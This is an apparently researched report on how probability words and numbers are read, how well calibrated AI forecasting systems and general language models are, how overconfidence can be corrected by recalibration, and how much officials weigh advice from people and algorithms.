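In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Others read 65% and 80% in place of those words. Among 199 officials at one military college, those who saw numbers supported the raid less than those who saw words (4.52 compared with 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to wait for more information (4.11 compared with 3.14).

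The other 208 officials also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Stating probabilities as numbers lowered their overall support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance, but it lowered support for the same version of the raid by 0.92. Among the online workers, support fell by 0.45 across all the scenarios. Numbers didn't consistently increase support for any of the actions, so the fear that they embolden decision-makers looks mistaken.

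The researchers couldn't say why numbers made people more cautious. One possible reason is that percentages are easier to combine. The chance that the hostages are at the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which would be hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely".

The numbers may also have made the raid look worse than the words did. The researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands and used the middle of each, rounded to the nearest 5%. This put "unlikely", their term for the risk to civilians, at 35%. People in the 2015 survey read "likely", "highly likely" and "unlikely" as 70%, 90% and 20%. On those readings, the raid has a 63% chance of success and a 20% chance of harming civilians. Some of the added caution may therefore have come from removing an overly hopeful reading of the words.

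Numbers had a different effect on people who made the estimates. In a second experiment, the same 208 officials and 1,561 other online workers answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard terms. The researchers converted all answers to the same coarse steps to compare them fairly. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, or 6% to 11% worse under other ways of converting the words. They were also more certain, putting about 76% on the answer they favored, compared with 69% for those who used words.

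Friedman and his coauthors suggest that someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt starts at 100% and comes down to 95% or 90%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference between words and numbers, and the format made no significant difference among those who scored better than the median. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials were overconfident in both formats, but that two minutes of training reduced the problem. An institution could therefore train its staff instead of avoiding numbers.

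The two experiments apply to different stages of consulting an AI advisor. When an official reads the AI's forecast, a percentage will probably make her more careful than words would. But if a rule requires her to record her own percentage before she reads the forecast, she may commit to a bolder estimate than she would have given in words.

### The objection that the scale is cumbersome

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former US analyst in The Cipher Brief, calls the ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome". The writer has worked on thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the scale. Analysts often share their best insights by email or phone, where a seven-step scale rarely fits. The piece also argues that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, and proposes four categories instead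 of seven.

The claim that analysts rarely use the scale comes from experience and may well be right. But when analysts write "likely" without referring to the scale, readers still have to guess what they mean. The complaint about precision is weaker, because only the categories at the two ends of the scale are as narrow as five percentage points, and "likely" covers 25.

Finer distinctions also appear to carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them into categories like those in the official scales made them less accurate. Still, the loss should be small for any one forecast. If a category is 25 points wide, calibrated forecasts are spread evenly across it, and readers assume its midpoint, rounding adds only about 0.005 to the Brier score on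 average. Misreading a word by 20 points adds 0.04. For an institution worried about overconfidence, the number of categories matters less than whether readers know what they mean.

Percentages avoid both problems, because no one has to memorize a glossary. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's version of the scale had 34 terms. The Canadian analysts described earlier put numbers in their internal drafts and were accurate, so ordinary analysts can use percentages. The experiment on producing estimates partly supports the critics, but mainly for weak or untrained forecasters.

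The proposed replacement also has a flaw, because one of its four categories is "possible", for 30% to 50%, and people don't agree on what that word means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, reports that people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The former analyst also suggests asking an AI system for a probability, and reports that ChatGPT, given the new scale, called a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "possible".

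### What language models mean by "likely"

When asked to define probability words, language models mostly agree with people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven terms, then compared the answers with an older synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people did, and most of their numbers were close to people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

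The models also tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people did. When a model writes "side effects are unlikely", the patient may therefore assume a lower risk than the model would give as a number.

Petridis and his coauthors then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fit, and in a separate query asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A capable model can evidently translate a probability into a sensible word and back.

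A model can understand probability words without using them accurately about its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer science questions and express its uncertainty in words. They worked out which number for each word best predicted whether the answers were correct. "Very likely" corresponded to 36%, while people take it to mean 85%, and "almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the same method gave plain "likely" a value of zero, perhaps because the model rarely used it. But GPT-4o had done well on the consistency test, with an average error of about 7 points, so the mismatch doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the words.

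Broader tests had similar results. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that across many models and tasks, the decisiveness of a model's wording generally did not match its underlying uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default instructions. Better prompts improved the match between wording and uncertainty by up to 61% in the MetaFaith tests, and additional training helped in the other project. An institution therefore shouldn't assume that a model's default hedging reflects its uncertainty, but it may be able to improve the hedging through prompts or training.

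Asking a model for a number instead of words doesn't guarantee less overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles with incomplete information. For example, if a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, the model should answer that it might be in the blue one. When the model answered in words, it was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases. When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80% of them. This resembles the finding that officials were more certain when they used percentages. However, a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off is a poor guide to larger ones.

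AI systems also put other forecasters' probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models the output of a simulated forecasting system and asked them to choose among seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each model usually picked the same term for the same input, but the models didn't reliably choose stronger terms for higher probabilities. The subject of the forecast, such as floods, cancer or gambling, also affected the choice.

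The researchers then gave the models the central probability instead of having them work it out. This reduced the effect of the subject but didn't fix the wording. The models did even worse at describing how uncertain the forecast was, a task similar to rating analytic confidence. The models included GPT-5.4, but most were small, and the score also penalized models for leaving some of the seven terms unused. These results therefore don't show how often a leading model would choose a misleading word in a summary.

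A model's own beliefs can also affect how it interprets other people's expressions of probability. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described something they believed to be true. People did this much less. An AI system that summarizes an analyst's report might therefore state the judgments it agrees with more strongly than the analyst did, and the others more weakly.

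### How a 65% forecast becomes 85%

Suppose a well-calibrated AI forecaster gives the ceasefire a 65% chance of holding. Another AI system summarizes the forecast for the official and writes that the ceasefire will "likely" hold. This is correct under ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. The official takes "likely" to mean 85%, which is above that range. In the 2015 survey, the median reading of "likely" was 70%, give or take about 11 points, so 85% is high but plausible.

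If she adopts that figure as her own, she is overconfident by 20 points. Over many such judgments, misreading the word this way would give her a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. The original forecasts would have scored 0.23.

A reader who took "likely" to mean 55% might err in the opposite direction and hesitate when they should act. But the vague word poses a particular risk for this official, who was 90% sure before she asked. If she takes "likely" to mean 85%, she will think the AI's estimate nearly matches her own, and moving a third of the way toward it will leave her at 88%. If the summary had given the figure as 65%, the disagreement would have been obvious, and the same adjustment would have brought her down to 82%.

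The summary could have read "likely (65%)". She would then have known what the forecaster meant, but that would help her only if events the forecaster gives a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time.

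## How well calibrated AI forecasts are

The argument that AI advice amplifies overconfidence rests on the premise that the AI overstates its certainty. Whether it does depends on the kind of AI an official consults. Several companies build systems for forecasting, which search the news, forecast the same question several times and combine the results. By mid-2026 the best of them were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and the few direct measurements of their calibration suggest that it is fairly good. General models that answer without looking anything up are usually overconfident. In a test of models from 2025, their confidence in their answers was 5 to 16 percentage points too high, and a 2026 model overestimated its chances of solving mathematical problems by about 50 percentage points.

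### Forecasting systems and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If Cassi's system, the highest ranked, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was 14% to 16%.

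Some of the test's questions come from data series such as stock prices, and others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. On the data questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. On the platform questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares newer systems with them through a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. It also notes that the margins of error overlap a lot, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters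 normally discuss and revise them. The company also objects to questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which are unlike those governments ask forecasters.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair. The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem in its FutureEval series by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

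| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Good Judgment's reply cited Metaculus's earlier seasons as evidence that professionals were still well ahead. The 2026 results make that argument out of date, but only the best bots matched the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points in the summer, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. An institution that picks a forecasting system without checking its record could easily get a poor one.

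The AI systems may also be partly copying people, which is harder to rule out. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price on some questions, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that repeats a good market's price will look accurate and well calibrated, but an official may ask about a ceasefire for which there is no market price to copy.

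A newer test suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight general models a search tool that blocked prediction-market sites and returned only material published before July 1, 2026. They scored the models on events after that date. On 54 questions that also had a prediction market, six of the eight models came close to the market's accuracy. Without search, all eight did worse than the market. The models could evidently gather from public sources much of what traders knew, although 54 questions is a small sample.

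### Why an accurate forecaster can still be overconfident

These rankings measure accuracy, and a system can score well on accuracy while being considerably overconfident. A system that gives 99% to events that happen 85% of the time, and 1% to events that happen 15% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.147. It would have scored 0.128 if it had said 85% and 15%. Being 14 points too sure worsens its score by only about 0.02, because the score squares the gap, and the system still does far better than someone who says 50% every time. But if an official will withdraw troops only when a ceasefire is at least 90% likely to hold, a forecast of 99% instead of 85% would change the decision.

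The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, and lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If 30% of the events happen, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is also the score a forecaster would get by saying 30% every time.

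FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, published this breakdown in April 2026 for its own agent and four others, each built on a general model from early 2026. The agents researched 1,417 questions using a frozen collection of documents.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
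| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Grok's agent was better calibrated than Gemini's but less accurate, because it was worse at telling which events would happen. All five agents were fairly well calibrated. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of 4 to 11 points, compared with 33 points for the officials in Friedman's survey when they said 90%. FutureSearch designed the test and its own agent came first, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking, but the company had no obvious reason to overstate its competitors' calibration.

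*Foresight Arena* (2026) also found low calibration error and substantial resolution in AI agents forecasting prediction-market questions. Accuracy and calibration often improve together. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), the better models tended to have both lower calibration error and higher resolution. But an institution can't infer a system's calibration from its accuracy ranking.

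Most AI studies report a different measure, expected calibration error. Researchers group the forecasts by stated probability, such as 80–90%, and find the gap in each group between the average forecast and how often the events happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Because they don't square the gaps, an error of 0.12 means the forecasts were off by 12 percentage points on average. The measure doesn't show whether the forecasts were too extreme or not extreme enough.

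In Wang and her colleagues' test, two models of similar accuracy differed widely in calibration. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, had Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18 but expected calibration errors of 0.058 and 0.110. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.06 by chance on 287 questions spread evenly over ten groups, so GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to tell from perfect calibration. Search reduced the calibration error of seven of the eight models. A general model with a good search tool therefore already has much of what a forecasting system needs, though an older or smaller one may still do badly. In *ForecastCompass* (2026), a basic agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, had an average error of 0.177 over six weeks of questions.

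### General models without search

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models from 2025 on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. The models received only the text of each question. Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

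The largest of these errors are probably inflated. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no verdict and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2's verdict was "no" 231 times, yet it gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in its verdict instead. If it answered "no" and wrote 95% to mean it was nearly certain of "no", Nel's scoring treated it as nearly certain of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B have the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities are mostly consistent with its verdicts.

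Nel's figures also allow a comparison between each model's confidence in its verdicts and how often those verdicts were right, which avoids this problem.

| Model | Reported calibration error | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
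| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, despite instructions to be calibrated. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. But this test gives little support to the claim that reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 no longer stands out and Nel compared different companies' models instead of testing one model with and without extended reasoning.

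### Forecasts about science and mathematics

The same model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly overconfident on another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between 2024 and early 2026 on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. On multiple-choice questions about which method would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4, from 2026, got 79% right with a calibration error of 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, got 70% right with an error of 0.022.

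Other questions were about whether an advance would happen by a certain date. All six models were right only about half the time on these, no better than guessing, and all were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.16 to 0.31. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by slightly altering real findings to create many of the false statements, such as a claim that a drug would work without an effect that it turned out to have. A model that can't tell a real finding from an altered one should give a probability of about 50%, but these models' probabilities were more extreme.

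The questions weren't impossible, however. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research, people who saw the same evidence as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 73% right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. Many of the events had already happened when the people answered, so hindsight may have helped them, although the researchers told them to skip anything they recognized.

The study that found the most overconfidence had a model predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier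 score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by predicting 10% for every problem.

The model's confidence was still somewhat informative. If one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, there was a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one a higher probability. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the problems it rated most likely, as long as she didn't take the percentages literally.

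Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, but the researchers had the model choose problems it expected to solve, which probably made its overconfidence look worse. Anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will tend to pick those whose chances they have overestimated. An official who asks an AI system which of twenty possible operations is most likely to succeed has the same problem, because the model might be well calibrated over all twenty and still be too optimistic about its first choice.

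### Where the overconfidence comes from

Training may be part of the explanation. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This training penalizes a model much more for putting 99% on the wrong word than for putting 60% on it, so it encourages well-calibrated probabilities for words. It doesn't directly encourage calibration in the percentage that the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Nel's suggestion that this training doesn't penalize misplaced confidence is therefore only partly right. In earlier work that Nel reviews, the confidence that models stated often differed from the probabilities they assigned internally.

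Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident. Nel proposes this as a hypothesis but doesn't test it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after this stage. On exam-style questions, its probabilities matched its accuracy closely before the training and noticeably less well afterward. That was only one model, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that later assistants don't always have this problem.

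Developers can also train models directly for calibration, but a calibrated model's forecasts may still be uninformative. Wang and colleagues included two models trained this way, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, both from autumn 2026. Without search, they had Brier scores of about 0.26 and 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.21.

Models can make new errors when they research a question. In the records of failed forecasts, Wang and her colleagues found models that trusted a specific rumor on social media over a newer official statement. Other models applied a true fact about one case to a different one. On some questions the public consensus was wrong, so searching only confirmed the mistake. For example, every published forecast overestimated one film's opening weekend. Khaitan and colleagues report a similar failure in mathematics, where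 the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. In such cases the model has real evidence but overestimates how much it shows.

### How recalibration works

If a system's overconfidence is consistent, an institution can correct it with a formula. The usual one works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$, written $\text{logit}(p)$, is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

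$$\text{logit}(p') = a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b.$$

A forecast of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, this becomes 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.66, which corresponds to odds of 1.93 to 1, or a probability of about 66%.

| The AI states | After correction with $a = 0.3$, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 53% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 97% | 74% |
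| 99% | 80% |

When $b$ is 0, this is the formula Mandel and Barnes used for the Canadian analysts, whose underconfident forecasts needed an $a$ of 2.2. Overconfident forecasts need a value below 1, which pulls them toward 50%. A value of 0.3 is severe but realistic. In Nel's test, when GPT-5.2's stated confidence was above 90%, it averaged about 96%, and the model was right about 72% of the time. With $a = 0.3$, a confidence of 96% becomes 72%.

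The number $b$ moves every forecast in the same direction, which corrects a forecaster who says "yes" too readily. Friedman's officials needed both corrections. Setting $a$ to about 0.24 and $b$ to about −0.24 would turn their 90% into 57% and their 10% into 32%, which match how often those statements were true. The model that attempted the conjectures mainly needed a large negative $b$. Pulling its average estimate of 62% toward 50% could not bring it down to 10%, but leaving $a$ at 1 and setting $b$ to −2.6 would bring it to 11%.

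Forecasting systems already use this kind of correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that it raised one system's accuracy on ForecastBench questions by 1.48 points, on a scale where forecasting 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The gain was only 0.72 points when the system was also given the crowd's forecast, because that forecast had already corrected some of the errors.

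Recalibration can't add knowledge, however. *Calibeating* (2022) shows mathematically that replacing each stated probability with the rate at which events given that probability happened removes the calibration error but leaves the rest of the Brier score unchanged. In FutureSearch's test, perfect recalibration would have improved the Grok agent's score only from 0.165 to 0.162, still well behind the others.

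### Why rare crises are hard to correct for

To estimate $a$ and $b$, the institution needs a fairly long record of forecasts whose outcomes it knows. Suppose a system's 90% forecasts come true 66% of the time in the long run. After ten of them, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The institution would need nearly 90 resolved forecasts at that level to estimate the true rate to within 10 percentage points either way. Fitting one curve to forecasts at every level makes better use of the data, but only if the same formula suits them all.

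The questions in the record must also resemble the new question. GPT-5.4 needed almost no correction on Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, so its best value of $a$ there would be close to 1. When asked whether an advance would happen, it did no better than guessing, so the best value would be close to 0. A rule fitted to the multiple-choice answers would not have corrected its overconfidence about those advances. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) found that different forecasting methods made different errors depending on where the questions came from. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, name calibration on questions unlike those in the record as an unsolved problem.

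The public tests contain few questions like the official's. Nel's 300 questions included 83 about sports and six in the world affairs category. Wang and her colleagues can generate new questions for any past date and score a new model immediately, which helps when developers replace their models every few months. But many of their questions concern scheduled events, such as company earnings and central bank decisions. Searching either barely improved the models' forecasts on geopolitics or made them worse. The researchers think this is because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions.

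An institution could get a longer record by pooling the AI's forecasts about ceasefires with its forecasts about coups, border clashes and disputed elections. But a correction based on the pooled record would be right for this ceasefire only if the AI errs about ceasefires in the same way as it errs about the other events. If its 90% forecasts about ceasefires were already well calibrated, correcting them to 66% would make them underconfident by 24 points.

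## How much decision-makers move toward advice

How far people move toward advice limits both the good and the harm an AI advisor can do. Recalibrating the advisor, even perfectly, has no effect on an official who ignores it. In experiments, people move on average a little over a third of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. A group of US national security professionals moved less, and the advice they ignored would have improved their forecasts.

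### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists usually measure this movement with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

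Suppose a border official is 90% sure that a ceasefire will hold. An AI advisor estimates 60%, and she settles on 81%. She has moved 9 of the 30 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is (81 − 90) / (60 − 90) = 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

The formula can't be used when the judge and the advisor agree. If the AI also estimates 90%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even if the agreement makes her 95% sure. Very small gaps between their estimates can produce extreme weights, so researchers often exclude those cases.

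An average weight can also hide very different reactions to advice. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and they seldom adopted the advice outright. But in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised. Suppose ten officials are each 90% sure and an AI tells them 60%. If four stay at 90% and six move halfway, to 75%, the average weight is 0.3, but four officials are as confident as they were before the advice.

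### When movement reduces overconfidence

Let $p$ be the probability that the official gives to the outcome she thinks more likely, and let $a$ be how often she is right when she says $p$. Her overconfidence is $p - a$. The AI gives the same outcome a probability of $s$, and she gives its advice a weight of $w$, so her final probability is $p + w(s - p)$. If the advice doesn't change her accuracy, her overconfidence becomes

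$$(p - a) + w(s - p).$$

If a decision-maker is overconfident, advice less extreme than her own view ($s < p$) reduces her overconfidence, and more extreme advice increases it. The weight she gives the advice determines the size of the change but not its direction. The table applies this to a policymaker who, like the officials in Friedman's survey, is 90% sure and right 57% of the time, so she starts out overconfident by 33 points.

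| The AI says | Overconfidence at weight 0.1 | At weight 0.3 | At weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 80% | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| 100% | 34 | 36 | 38 |

The policymaker is already 90% confident, so the AI's advice can lower her overconfidence by more than it can raise it. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, an AI estimate of 100% raises her overconfidence by 3 points, while an estimate of 60% lowers it by 9.

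Moving far toward cautious advice can also make a decision-maker underconfident. If she is 90% sure but right 80% of the time, moving halfway toward an advisor's estimate of 60% lowers her confidence to 75%, which is 5 points below her accuracy.

If the advice also raises a judge's accuracy by $g$, her overconfidence grows only if $w(s - p)$ is larger than $g$.

### Why people discount advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate of the average weight, 0.39, based on 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. Its checks suggested that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

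Bailey and colleagues regard 0.5 as the rational weight to give advice, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates cancels some of the error in each. People generally give advice less weight than this, which Yaniv and Kleinberger described in 2000 as egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimates but not those behind anyone else's. An AI advisor can explain its reasons at length, which might make people discount its advice less, whether or not the reasons are good.

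Yaniv and Kleinberger also argued that judges form a view of an advisor's reputation, and that they give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice. People would then treat an average advisor much like a poor one. The meta-analysis fits this fairly well. The average weight on advice was 0.32 for advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for those with neutral descriptions and 0.48 for those who sounded highly competent. If the official is 90% sure and the AI's estimate is 60%, she would move to about 80%, 79% and 76% respectively.

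Bailey and colleagues also report that perceived quality predicted the weight people gave to advice. Their claim that actual accuracy did not predict it goes further than their evidence. Accuracy did predict the weight when they tested it alone, and they left it out of the combined analysis because they could classify only 35% of the results by accuracy. Still, a judge who sees only a description of the advisor has little other basis for weighing the advice, so an institution that calls its AI "validated" may increase its influence without improving its forecasts.

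When the advisor was described neutrally, people also moved further toward its advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasting stock prices (55% of the way), than on questions with a definite answer (35%). Officials might therefore move further toward advice about a ceasefire than about the length of a border. But the meta-analysis cites earlier research in which people who were more confident took less advice, so the official who is 90% sure may move less than average.

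Discounting advice sacrifices little accuracy when the advisor is no better than the judge. If their errors are independent and equally large, moving halfway toward the advice cuts the judge's expected squared error by 50%, and moving 39% of the way cuts it by 48%. Discounting sacrifices more accuracy when the advisor is much better. If the errors are independent but the advisor's are typically half as large, moving 80% of the way is best and cuts the expected squared error by 80%, while moving 39% of the way cuts it by only 59%. An official consulting one of the best forecasting systems may well be in this position.

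The loss from underweighting advice also grows with the number of advisors. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that people give a group of opinions about the same total weight, almost regardless of how many there are. An official who consults four independent forecasters may therefore move little further toward their advice than if she had consulted one.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people discount machines more than they discount other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of how well MBA students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some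 had seen how the model performed in practice rounds, some had seen how the person performed, and others had seen both or neither.

The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen neither perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

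*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way from their original guess toward the estimate, and the second group moved 30%. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when predicting the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers, asked to guess the result of the attraction experiment, predicted that people would favor human advice.

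The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst's studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform preferred it or chose it about as often as a human forecast. People also favor their own judgment over other people's. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's tasks without showing any past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another person, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

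Most officials who ask an AI about a ceasefire won't learn for months whether its forecast was right, so, like Logg's participants, they must decide how much to trust it without that feedback. But the argument that AI can correct overconfidence relies on institutions scoring forecasts, and a published record includes the AI's misses. Even if an advisor is perfectly calibrated, about 30% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance won't happen. If officials react as Dietvorst's participants did, seeing those misses could lead them to abandon an AI whose record justifies trusting it. However, officials can give an AI less weight without dropping it, an option Dietvorst's participants didn't have.

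### National security professionals discounted all advice

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts about 2016 and 2017. They then saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and could revise their answers. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave both sources little weight, below the 0.3 that Logg and colleagues regard as typical.

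This reduced the professionals' accuracy. Their final forecasts were worse than the online workers' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but about as accurate when the same advice was labeled as coming from a human.

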